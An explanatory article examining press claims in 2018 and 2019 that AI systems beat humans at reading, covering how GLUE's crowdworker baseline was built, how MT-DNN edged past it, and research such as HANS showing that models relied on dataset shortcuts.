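# Press coverage of AI beating humans on the GLUE language understanding benchmark

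## What GLUE measured and where its human score came from

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a 2018 benchmark that scores computer systems on nine fixed tests of English. On 6 June 2019 a Microsoft system called MT-DNN scored 87.6, against an estimated 87.1 for people. Later that year the result reached general readers under headlines such as Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* How fair that claim is depends on what the nine tests contain and who the humans were.

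The idea for GLUE came from Sam Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University (NYU). In late 2017, according to Quanta Magazine, he thought that computers still understood written English poorly, and he wanted measurable evidence. He built the benchmark with colleagues at NYU, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind. Wang, Singh and colleagues wrote in *GLUE* (2018) that most language systems of the time handled one task and struggled with unfamiliar data. They reasoned that a system that did well on many different tasks, some with little training data, would have to carry knowledge of English from one task to another. Bowman gave a more practical motive in a November 2019 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*. Researchers from outside the field had begun to try new techniques on language tasks but did not always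 pick tasks that were still open problems, so GLUE gave them a ready-made set.

### Nine tasks and one number

GLUE's designers built the main test from nine existing datasets that other researchers already regarded as hard. They put the datasets in a common format, in which every item is a sentence or a pair of sentences and the answer is a label or, in one task, a number.

| Task | What the system must decide | Training items | Test items |
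|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| QQP | Are these two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | 391,000 |
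| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 |
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence imply this reading of its pronoun? | 634 | 146 |

An MNLI or RTE item might pair "President Trump landed in Iraq for the start of a seven-day visit" with the statement that he is on an overseas visit, and the right answer is that the first implies the second. WNLI items look similar but depend on working out what a pronoun refers to. In one of Bowman's examples, "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry" is followed by "Joan was hungry". The right answer is yes, but the grammar doesn't show who "she" is, so a reader has to know why people give out candy. Experts write such sentences, called Winograd schemas, to defeat simple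 statistical methods. None of the GLUE tasks involves reading an article or a story.

To enter, a team runs its system on test items whose answers are hidden and uploads the predictions to a website, which scores them and ranks the entry on a public leaderboard. Most tasks are scored by accuracy. QQP and MRPC add F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. CoLA uses a correlation on which uninformed guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 100. The site averages the two measures for tasks that have both, and the GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. The human score of 87.1 is therefore an average across tasks, not the percentage of questions that people got right. The 146 items of WNLI count as much toward it as the 391,000 of QQP.

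### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the climb from 70

The best system the designers tried at launch scored 70.0 (Quanta Magazine gives 69). Wang and colleagues concluded that "solving GLUE is beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". In June 2018 the AI company OpenAI took the lead with GPT, which scored 72.8. In October Google's BERT scored 80.5.

GPT's and BERT's scores both came from pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict words in a large body of ordinary text before it is trained on any particular task. GPT learned to predict the next word. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes picking out 15 percent of the word pieces at random, hiding most of them, and training the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT's pretraining text was 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and nobody had to label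 it because the original words served as the answers.

In the next step, fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer suited to one task and train the whole network further on that task's labelled examples. For BERT, this took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, so BERT's score of 80.5 came from several models with a common starting point.

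In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) built MT-DNN (Multi-Task Deep Neural Network) on BERT. They trained the shared network on the GLUE tasks together, with a separate top layer for each task, and then fine-tuned it on each one. Tasks with few examples could then benefit from related tasks with many. On RTE, for example, MT-DNN scored 81.4, compared with BERT's 70.1. MT-DNN's overall GLUE score was 82.7 in February 2019 and 83.9 by late May.

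### The human baseline

GLUE had no human score until February 2019. The score of 87.1 comes from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), whose title refers to BERT and an earlier model, ELMo, which share their names with Muppets. They hired crowdworkers, people who label data for pay, through an online platform called Hybrid. For each task, workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples, with a button that revealed the correct answers. Those who got less than 65 percent right in practice could not continue. The researchers deliberately set this threshold low, and workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones, so it probably screened out little beyond carelessness. Practice paid about $7.60 an hour on average and the main work about $17.

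For the main work, the researchers drew 500 items at random from each task's test set, or 145 for WNLI. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority answer became the human answer. Because MNLI has three possible labels, about 2 percent of its items ended in a tie. The researchers broke these ties by choosing the label that was more frequent in a separate development set. For STS-B, they averaged the five ratings. They sent the results privately to the GLUE organisers for scoring.

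| Task | Crowdworkers | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 80.8/86.3 | 85.4/89.3 | 88.2/91.1 |
| STS-B | 92.7/92.6 | 87.6/86.5 | 89.5/89.0 |
| QQP | 80.4/59.5 | 89.3/72.1 | 89.6/72.7 |
| MNLI | 92.0/92.8 | 86.7/85.9 | 87.9/87.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 |

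(MT-DNN's QNLI figure comes from a slightly revised test set, the other two from the original.)

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative, meaning that people could probably do better. The CoLA results are one reason to agree. CoLA's creators had earlier asked five linguistics PhD students to judge 200 of its sentences, and the students' majority answers scored 71.3, which was 4.9 points above the crowdworkers. The sentences come from books and articles on linguistic theory. The crowdworkers were told to decide whether a native speaker of English had said the sentence, which is a sensible way to explain the task to non-linguists but differs slightly from how a linguist would understand it.

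On QQP, which tests whether two questions ask the same thing, people scored more than 12 F1 points below BERT. The researchers did not have the material that Quora's labellers had worked from, and they could not find simple instructions that matched the labels. In their random sample of the data, for example, questions about preparing for a job interview and preparing for one's *first* job interview are labelled as the same, but asking which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education and asking which countries offer Indian students free education are labelled as different. BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs from which to learn whatever convention the labellers followed, while the crowdworkers had 20, so their low score at least partly measures how well people guess an unstated rule.

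To test this explanation, the researchers looked only at items on which all five workers agreed, which should exclude many of those the instructions didn't clearly cover. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. People moved ahead of BERT on MRPC but still trailed it on QQP. Choosing items by human agreement also removes the ones that people find truly hard, so 93.7 is not what careful people would score on the whole test. But the experiment suggests that muddled labels had lowered the crowdworkers' scores more than BERT's.

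People and models also differed in how many examples they had to learn from. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its average GLUE score fell to 68.5, and with 5,000 it reached only 75.8.

However, the human score of 87.1 came from a majority vote of five hastily trained crowdworkers. Such a vote usually beats a typical member of the group because individual mistakes cancel out, so a single crowdworker would probably have scored lower.

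Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, object that on RTE the crowdworkers answered 500 items while the systems answered all 3,000. A random sample should not favour either side, but it adds noise, and by the usual formula a score of 93.6 on 500 items could be off by about two points in either direction. Tedeschi and colleagues also complain that benchmark papers often omit who the annotators were. Nangia and Bowman published their instructions, pay and screening rule, but not how many workers took part or what their backgrounds were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a more recent standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them.

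### How MT-DNN crossed the line

MT-DNN passed the study's human score before the study appeared in the proceedings of a conference in Florence in July 2019. It was 3.2 points below the crowdworkers on 24 May and half a point above them on 6 June, when the next system scored 86.3. In the post announcing the result, Microsoft (2019) attributed the improvement mainly to WNLI.

Until that spring, no system on the leaderboard had scored above 65.1 on WNLI, which is the score for answering "no" every time, since about 65 percent of the test items have that answer. The training set is tiny, and the development set repeats some of its sentences with the opposite labels, so a model that memorises its training data gets them wrong. The BERT team called WNLI "problematic" and left it out of its average, but Nangia and Bowman thought it exposed a real weakness in neural networks, since people scored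 95.9 on it.

WNLI supplies one reading of a pronoun, such as "Joan was hungry", and the system must accept or reject it. In May 2019 Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) changed the form of the question in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They blanked out the pronoun, gathered the nouns in the sentence as candidates, and used BERT to estimate how probable each one was in the gap. If "Joan" was the most probable, the answer was yes. This is close to the word-guessing on which BERT had been trained. With this method, and extra fine-tuning on pronoun puzzles from outside GLUE and 2.4 million gap sentences made automatically from Wikipedia, they reached 74.7, by their account the first score above the baseline.

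Microsoft's team built on this with a method that keeps the gap-filling score and adds a measure of how closely each candidate matches the pronoun in its context. The method picks the candidate with the highest average of the two scores. *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes it in full. Choosing among the candidates, rather than judging each one alone against a threshold, by itself added about 2.5 points on the development items. A single model scored 83.6 on the test, and a majority vote over the model's predictions from six successive rounds of training scored 89.0.

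It is hard to say how much of this was better understanding of pronouns. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020), Liu, Huang and colleagues, including Bowman, studied a sister dataset in SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor. They found that framing the task as multiple choice improved results by 2 to 6 points with no change to the underlying pretrained model, and they considered such gains irrelevant to the task's purpose. They did not study MT-DNN, but its method used the same framing.

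The effects on the average given here are this reference's own calculations from the published scores. The WNLI score rose 23.9 points, from 65.1 to 89.0, and because WNLI is one of nine tasks, this added about 2.7 points to the average. Without that gain, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, well below the crowdworkers. Even the six-way vote was enough to decide the result, because its eight additional correct answers out of 146 added 0.6 points to the average, more than the winning margin of 0.5.

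The comparison was just as sensitive to changes in the human scores. If the crowdworkers had matched the May 2019 leader on QQP, with 89.6/72.7 instead of 80.4/59.5, their task score would have risen by 11.2 points and their average by about 1.2, to 88.3, above MT-DNN's 87.6. If instead only their CoLA score were replaced with the linguistics students' 71.3, the human average would be 87.6, a tie.

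Even with the QQP correction, people would not have stayed ahead for long. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports a top GLUE score of 88.4 by early July, slightly above the adjusted human score, although systems at that time exceeded the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

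## What companies and news outlets wrote

By June 2019, readers had already seen the claim that AI could read better than people. It was based on results from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers a question by picking out a string of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba both passed the human score for exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word. People had scored 82.304, Alibaba's system scored 82.44 and Microsoft's scored 82.650, so the systems led by about 14 and 35 questions in every 10,000.

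### The SQuAD headlines of January 2018

Alibaba scored lower than Microsoft but made the larger claim. Its chief language scientist, Luo Si, spoke of "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on Alizila, the company's news site. Microsoft claimed in its headline that its system could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a person". In the post, Allison Linn also quoted Ming Zhou, a research manager, who thought people were still much better at complex and nuanced language.

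The companies also disagreed about who had been first. In *For Some Definition of "Read" and "Answer"*, the blogger Patrick Durusau (2018) called Linn's post clickbait and quoted it at length, including her dates of 3 January for Microsoft's submission and 5 January for Alibaba's. Alibaba dated its own score to 11 January and Microsoft's to 12 January.

Alibaba issued its statement on Monday 15 January, and most of the early stories followed its version. Bloomberg's headline was *Alibaba's AI Outguns Humans in Reading Test*. Fortune ran the Bloomberg story as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do*. The new headline left out the word "test", but the first sentence of the story mentioned a Stanford test. CNN's story, which the television station WTKR carried as *Computers are getting better than humans at reading*, begins "The robots are coming, and they can read". In the Mercury News,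 *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test* (Lee, 2018) listed reading comprehension after chess and Go among human defeats.

Several outlets connected the result to jobs after Luo said the technology could gradually be used for customer service, museum tutorials and answering patients' questions, "decreasing the need for human input in an unprecedented way". CNN took this as an acknowledgement that a significant number of workers would probably lose their jobs. Newsweek's headline, as recorded in Georgia Tech's list of outside news items, was "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk", although SQuAD does not measure effects on employment.

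News outlets soon strengthened Microsoft's more modest wording too. Fox Business shortened it to *Microsoft Created AI That Reads Just as Well as Humans*, dropping the mention of answering questions about a document. The trade site WinBuzzer changed "as well as a person" to "better than a human".

Objections began the same day. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI claims, warned on Twitter of "grossly misleading reports". He argued that a good score on SQuAD shows that a machine can highlight the relevant part of a text, which it could do without understanding the text. The Next Web used his tweets in an article criticizing the Newsweek headline, but wrongly told readers that the systems could search all of Wikipedia.

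A Valley News story included more objections. Stephen Merity, a researcher at the software company Salesforce, pointed out that the systems could not signal when a paragraph lacked the answer and would always "spit you back something". Pranav Rajpurkar, one of SQuAD's creators, had called Alibaba's result "a great start to 2018" on Twitter, but in the story he said there was still "quite a big jump" before machines could truly read.

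On 17 January The Verge published James Vincent's *No, machines can't read better than humans*. Percy Liang, another of SQuAD's creators, told Vincent that a system can answer a question about when someone was born by detecting the word "when" and looking for a date in the passage. He said even elementary school reading tests are harder because they include questions about why a character did something.

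The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the most complete correction, *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), and its answer was "They're not." Much of the article is about the human score. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, said people were tested "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". In one example, the human score fell because one worker gave "Edinburgh" as the home of the Scottish Parliament while two others gave the parliament building. The workers had about 24 seconds and earned about six cents for each answer. So the 17.7 percent of answers counted as wrong include some that came from vague questions or harmless differences in wording, as well as real mistakes.

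Goldberg's objection applies less well to GLUE because Nangia and Bowman tested people specifically to compare them with machines. Marcus's objection would need new evidence about how GLUE systems reach their answers, since those systems don't highlight passages.

Linn had written for Microsoft that the technology would help drivers find answers in a dense car manual, and the company later published a test of this use. In *Bringing the power of machine reading comprehension to specialized documents* (2019), T. J. Hazen described a newer, BERT-based system trained on 400,000 general questions, including SQuAD's. It scored 0.65 on a car manual, where 1 means complete overlap with the reference answers. A system trained on 94,000 questions about cars scored 0.83. The same post still credits Microsoft with being the first to reach "parity with human performance" on SQuAD.

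### The GLUE stories of 2019

The technology news site Synced reported the GLUE result on 18 June 2019 in *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score*. The announcement on Microsoft's developer blogs is dated 25 June and contains no quotes from executives or forecasts about jobs. On 14 August, Facebook AI (2019) helped launch SuperGLUE and promoted its own BERT-based system, RoBERTa, which had scored 88.5 on GLUE. VentureBeat covered the launch that day, and in late September it reported that ALBERT, a system from Google and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, had reached 89.4 on GLUE.

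Quanta Magazine published its feature on 17 October. In December, MIT Technology Review's *Baidu has a new trick for teaching AI the meaning of language* reported that the Chinese company Baidu had become the first to pass 90. All of these stories were based on the same human score, 87.1.

| 2019 | Publisher | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Synced | "Surpasses Human Baselines"; "in terms of macro-average score" |
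| 25 June | Microsoft | "Achieves Human Performance Estimate"; "conservative estimate for human performance" |
| 14 August | Facebook AI | "surpassed human baseline performance"; "crossed human performance" |
| 14 August | VentureBeat | "above a human baseline average" |
| Late September | VentureBeat | "exceed human performance"; "outpaces average human performance" |
| 17 October | Quanta Magazine | "Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test"; "outrank human performance" |
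| December | MIT Technology Review | "the average person scores around 87 points" |

Only Microsoft used the word "estimate", and it called the estimate conservative, as Nangia and Bowman had. It wrote "achieves" in the headline and "surpassed" in the text. Microsoft described the result as "a milestone toward the goal of understanding natural language", which implies that the goal was still some way off. It was less careful in one sentence of the post, where it credited earlier versions of MT-DNN with "better scores than humans" on several tasks, including QQP, whose labelling rule is unclear.

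Microsoft's post is dated a week after Synced's article, so Synced did not drop the qualifier from the post. Synced reported that Microsoft had revealed few details and that many people were waiting to learn how the WNLI score had risen so much. It was probably working from the leaderboard, which lists the human scores as another entry to beat.

Synced misprinted the human score as 85.1, which turned MT-DNN's lead of half a point into one of 2.5 points. The article includes a remark that even educated people can struggle with WNLI, though the crowdworkers had scored 95.9 on it. But Synced was the only outlet to specify that MT-DNN had won on the "macro-average", the plain average of the task scores, which a system can win while losing on most of the tasks.

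Later in the year, the coverage shifted from an average of human scores to the score of an average person. VentureBeat's "human baseline average" in August could still mean the average of people's scores on the nine tasks. Its "average human performance" in September sounds like the performance of an average human. By December, MIT Technology Review wrote that an "average person" scores around 87. The human score of 87.1 came from majority votes rather than one person's answers, so an average person would probably score lower.

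MIT Technology Review's coverage was restrained in some ways. Its headline did not mention a contest with humans, and the article was mostly about a training method that Baidu had designed for Chinese and then found useful for English. But the article also said that GLUE includes picking out the names of people and organisations, which is not one of the nine tasks, and that a high scorer "can handle diverse reading comprehension tasks".

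Facebook AI moved from "human baseline performance" to "human performance" within two paragraphs. It then wrote that current models could not yet solve some tasks that humans solve perfectly, a limit missing from most of the news stories. Its example was a SuperGLUE task on cause and effect, on which people scored 100 percent and BERT 74. Facebook had a reason to stress both the victory and the limit, since it was introducing a harder test and needed readers to believe that models still had trouble with it but no longer with the old one. It also said that models had passed the human baseline within a year of GLUE's release, when it had taken them nearly 14 months.

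Of the 2019 headlines, Quanta Magazine's is the closest to those of 2018. Its first half, "Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test", would also have fit the SQuAD stories, and the article calls GLUE's sentence-level tasks "reading-comprehension tasks". The second half, "But Do They Understand?", raises the doubt that The Verge and Full Fact had to raise afterwards about SQuAD. Most of the article is about that question, with an extended comparison to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its trainer's unconscious cues. Quanta expressed doubt only about the machines, however. It reported that Bowman and a student added human scores in February 2019, but not that the scores were a conservative estimate or that the humans were briefly trained crowdworkers.

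### Alibaba and MS MARCO

Two weeks after MT-DNN passed the human score on GLUE, Alibaba made a much bolder claim, although its system's lead over humans was smaller. On 20 June 2019 the system scored 0.54 on MS MARCO, a Microsoft test built from questions people had typed into the Bing search engine, compared with a human score of 0.539. In Alizila's *Alibaba AI Beats Humans in Reading-Comprehension Test*, the company began by stating that, according to the test, its technology "is better at reading comprehension than humans".

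The AI's lead was on ROUGE-L, according to a tweet from the MS MARCO team that Tech Monitor reproduced. ROUGE-L gives an answer a higher score the more words it shares, in the same order, with answers that people wrote. People can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so a human score of 0.539 doesn't mean that they got almost half the questions wrong. A system trained on many examples may come closer to the usual phrasing than a person does, so a lead of 0.001 is very weak evidence about comprehension.

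In July, MIT Technology Review quoted Alibaba's phrase and replied that the program was not "better at reading comprehension than humans", in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Alibaba Claims New Record in AI Language Understanding*. The program had answered some questions about a subset of text better than people did on average, and the magazine attributed this to statistical pattern recognition without any grasp of meaning. Five months later, the magazine raised no such objection to GLUE in its Baidu story, possibly because that story contained no boast about humans for a reporter to test.

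Among trade outlets, PaySpace Magazine reprinted Alibaba's opening sentence unchanged, while Tech Monitor wrote that the system had "scored higher than a human" on a question-answering task. TVBEurope used nearly the same words as Tech Monitor, which suggests that both were following a press release. If so, Alibaba may have given reporters more careful wording than it used on its own site.

### How much attention the GLUE result received

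The surviving stories suggest that AI systems passed the human score on GLUE with little notice outside the field. When systems passed the human score on SQuAD in January 2018, Bloomberg, CNN, Newsweek, the Financial Times, the South China Morning Post and China's state news agency Xinhua all covered it within days. A web search for news stories about the GLUE result of June 2019 returns Synced's and little else. VentureBeat, which had reported on MT-DNN's gains over BERT in May, mentioned in one sentence of an August story about SuperGLUE that several systems had passed the human average. Quanta published the first substantial article for general readers four months after the GLUE result. The article then reached a wider public through Wired and through German and Spanish science magazines.

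These counts are rough. They overstate how much separate reporting SQuAD received, since Fortune and The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, both used Bloomberg's story. They may also understate the coverage of GLUE. Searches in English miss most of the Chinese press, which had good reason to follow a contest involving Alibaba and Baidu, and they miss newsletters, broadcasts and articles that mention "a language test" without naming it. Old articles also become hard to find. MIT Technology Review's July story, for instance, is now easier to find in Slashdot's excerpt than on the magazine's own site.

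Still, a search is much more likely to miss one article than many. When a news agency covers a story, copies remain on its customers' sites, as happened with SQuAD, but the search found no similar copies from June 2019. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GLUE received far less attention than SQuAD. The cause is harder to establish. One possible reason is that Alibaba gave reporters a quotable scientist and a prediction about work, while Microsoft gave them a blog post about pronouns.

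The evidence that Microsoft was generally the more careful company is weaker. Its wording was more modest than Alibaba's in January 2018 and June 2019, but those are only two comparisons. Microsoft also described itself as the only team to have "reached human parity" on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, and its 2021 headline about SuperGLUE used "surpasses human performance" without mentioning an estimate. Microsoft may have been more careful about GLUE because the people who measured the human score had themselves called it a conservative estimate, which gave Microsoft a careful phrase to copy.

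## What researchers said and what experiments on the models found

The researchers who ran GLUE agreed that machines had passed the human score. Wang, Bowman and colleagues wrote in the SuperGLUE paper, which gives results as of early July 2019, that recent models had "clearly surpassed estimates of non-expert human performance". "Clearly" was too strong for a lead of 1.3 points, since correcting the crowdworkers' low QQP score would remove nearly all of it. Most news stories left out the qualifiers "estimates" and "non-expert". The researchers also still saw "substantial scope for improvement towards GLUE's high-level goals".

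### Bowman's view from 2019 to 2020

In October 2019 Bowman told Quanta Magazine that BERT had "really learned something substantial about language" but was "definitely not understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way". He thought no single trick could solve all of GLUE, but the people who wrote some of its training data had left many small shortcuts that a model could pick up on. The reporter asked whether a future win on SuperGLUE might only mean that science had got better at teaching machines to the test. Bowman thought this was a good analogy. He said researchers had worked out how to pass the entrance exams for law and medical school, "and we might not actually be qualified to be doctors and lawyers".

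An entrance exam is useful because people who do well on it usually have other abilities that it doesn't test. Nobody had established that a high score indicated such abilities in a network trained on 393,000 MNLI examples.

In slides from November 2019, Bowman wrote "We clearly haven't solved NLU", meaning natural language understanding. He was also "pretty sure" that models hadn't solved even test items that closely resemble their training data, and he pointed to a 6-point gap between people and T5, a new Google model, on Winograd schemas. By summer 2020, he was instead asking how sure researchers could be either way about the second claim.

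In *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?* (late 2020), Bowman distinguished between tasks and datasets. He argued that the best systems had not solved the tasks, because they coped poorly with unfamiliar kinds of examples, but he was less sure about the datasets. He granted that models beat non-experts on nearly all language tasks with simple answers, such as a label, but said they "still fail frequently, sometimes in bizarre ways". In these terms, machines can beat humans on GLUE's datasets without being better at the task of reading.

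### Shortcuts on the inference task

Four months before MT-DNN passed the human score, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described a way to detect when models use a shortcut on MNLI, the GLUE task on whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answered "implied" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. This shortcut usually works on MNLI's training data, where they counted 2,158 pairs that fit it and only 261 that break it.

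Their test, HANS, is named after the horse Clever Hans. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. A model that follows the shortcuts gets half of them right.

| The model assumes that a sentence implies | Example in which this fails |
|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
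| Any complete clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on MNLI, including the smaller version of BERT, which scored 84 percent on MNLI. On HANS, the systems were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of sentence, but it got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

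Later researchers got similar results. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained the same version of BERT ten times. The models' average HANS score was 52 percent, and they answered "implied" for about 95 percent of the pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 9.5 percent on the word-overlap pairs that break the rule.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk also found HANS hard, averaging 76 percent, while three linguists averaged 97 percent. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "implied" (75 percent) or "not implied" (77 percent), so they were probably not using the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues contrasted the 76 percent with the crowdworkers' 92 percent on MNLI, but the MNLI figure came from majority votes, which accounts for some of the difference.

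Yoav Goldberg, who had criticised the human score on SQuAD, had found that the same version of BERT did well on grammar tests that require telling a subject from an object, so the failure does not show that it lacked this ability. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. They concluded that training on MNLI had done too little to make the model use its grammatical information. But when they left out the pairs in which a passive sentence implies its partner and kept those in which it does not, BERT got every example of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut about passives.

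HANS is strong evidence against the claim that machines read better than people, since a person who thought "The doctor was paid by the actor" meant that the doctor paid the actor would not be considered a good reader. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about GLUE scores, because the shortcut works on most of the relevant MNLI items and a model that uses it still earns those points. In May 2019 MT-DNN was also still 4 to 5 points behind the crowdworkers on MNLI, so its lead in the average came from other tasks. MT-DNN might have done better on HANS than the small BERT did, because it was built on the larger version of BERT. In his November 2019 slides, Bowman cited research by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues in which that version relied on such shortcuts much less.

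### An argument test outside GLUE

Quanta's other example came from a test that is not part of GLUE. Niven and Kao (2019) studied this test in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the system must choose the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. BERT's best score in 20 training runs was 77 percent, compared with 80 percent for untrained people.

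Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do this. They retrained it on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, so it had no argument to complete. Its best run still scored 71 percent. One clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64 percent of the items. In those items, the assumption with "not" was right 61 percent of the time. Quanta mentioned the 61 percent figure but not the 64 percent. Choosing the assumption with "not" where possible and guessing elsewhere would score only about 57 percent, so BERT must have combined many weaker clues.

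The researchers cancelled the clues by adding a copy of every item with the claim reversed, so that the other assumption became the correct one. Any telltale word then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53 percent and its average to 50, the score expected from guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

That conclusion is convincing for BERT as trained on this dataset, which has only 1,210 training items. It doesn't necessarily extend to GLUE, where most tasks have far more training examples. The result also doesn't change MT-DNN's score of 87.6. But it undermines the bolder headlines' assumption that a high score demonstrates skill, because BERT came within three points of people without doing the task the way they did.

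### The diagnostic sentences

GLUE included a set of sentence pairs written by experts, each labelled with the feature of language it tests. Every team on the leaderboard had to run its MNLI model on them, but the results did not count toward the GLUE score. In mid-2019 Wang and colleagues reported that models scored 0.42 and people 0.80, on a scale where guessing earns about 0 and a perfect score is 1. Models had improved on double negation but were near or below chance on some other features, and they still made errors on sentences with "or", among others.

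SuperGLUE kept these sentences and reduced the possible answers from three to two. On a scale of 100, BERT scored 23, BERT with extra training on related data scored 38, and people scored 77.

In talks in both 2019 and 2020, Bowman used an example from the part of the set on prepositional phrases. "I ate pizza with olives" implies "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not imply "I ate some friends". In both pairs, the second sentence is made entirely from words in the first, so a model that relied on word overlap would accept both. To tell them apart, a reader has to know that olives are a pizza topping and that the friends are sharing the meal. Next to the example, Bowman noted a 10-point gap between people and T5, which by then was well ahead of people on the GLUE average.

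These results were easier for reporters to find than HANS, because the GLUE site displayed them alongside the leaderboard. Anyone who looked up MT-DNN's score could have seen that models were still far behind people on sentences chosen to test understanding. But the gap does not measure how often a model would misread an ordinary newspaper article, because the experts picked features they expected to be revealing. Bowman later warned that tests written entirely by experts focus on features of language that experts already know how to describe.

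### Items on which people disagree

Bowman also had a reason to doubt the narrower claim about scores. People disagree about whether "I ate a burrito" implies "I ate a sandwich", and neither answer is a mistake. GLUE still has one official answer for each item, usually based on what a few people said. Bowman thought models were probably better than people at predicting the most common human answer, and in summer 2020 he asked whether such items were "making ML models look artificially good".

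Suppose 60 percent of people would say no to the burrito question, so the official answer is no. A single person has a 60 percent chance of matching it, and a majority vote of five people has about a 68 percent chance. A model that has learned from thousands of labelled examples how most people answer will match it every time. On a test full of such items, the model would look superhuman even if it understood each sentence only as well as an average person.

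Nangia and Bowman's data fit this explanation, since people's lead over BERT grew on the items where all five crowdworkers agreed. But those items were also easier for people, so the wider gap does not show how much disagreement had helped the machines. Bowman raised the problem as a question and did not estimate its size.

The winning margin was half a point, so a little disagreement would be enough to matter. But predicting what most people would say is a real language skill, since knowing a language partly means knowing how others use its words. Bowman proposed a test of at least 100,000 items on which people agree 99 percent of the time, to avoid "spurious 'superhuman performance' results".

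### What the failures mean

Other researchers also voiced doubts in Quanta Magazine. Tal Linzen, who helped create HANS, wanted to know whether models understood language or were "picking up weird tricks that happen to work" on the usual datasets. He found the stream of papers on improved versions of BERT "extremely boring". Anna Rogers, a computational linguist at the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, argued that a fine-tuned BERT models one task, or even one dataset, rather than language in general. The HANS results support her argument, because BERT had learned a rule that holds in MNLI but not in English generally.

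Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, wanted to fix the data. Her method, adversarial filtering, uses algorithms to remove examples that are repetitive or give the answer away. She said BERT's performance could then fall significantly, while people's fell less. Bowman agreed that filtering produced good training data but worried about using it to build benchmarks. If designers pick items because current models get them wrong, a new model can rank higher by making different mistakes, even if it doesn't make fewer overall.

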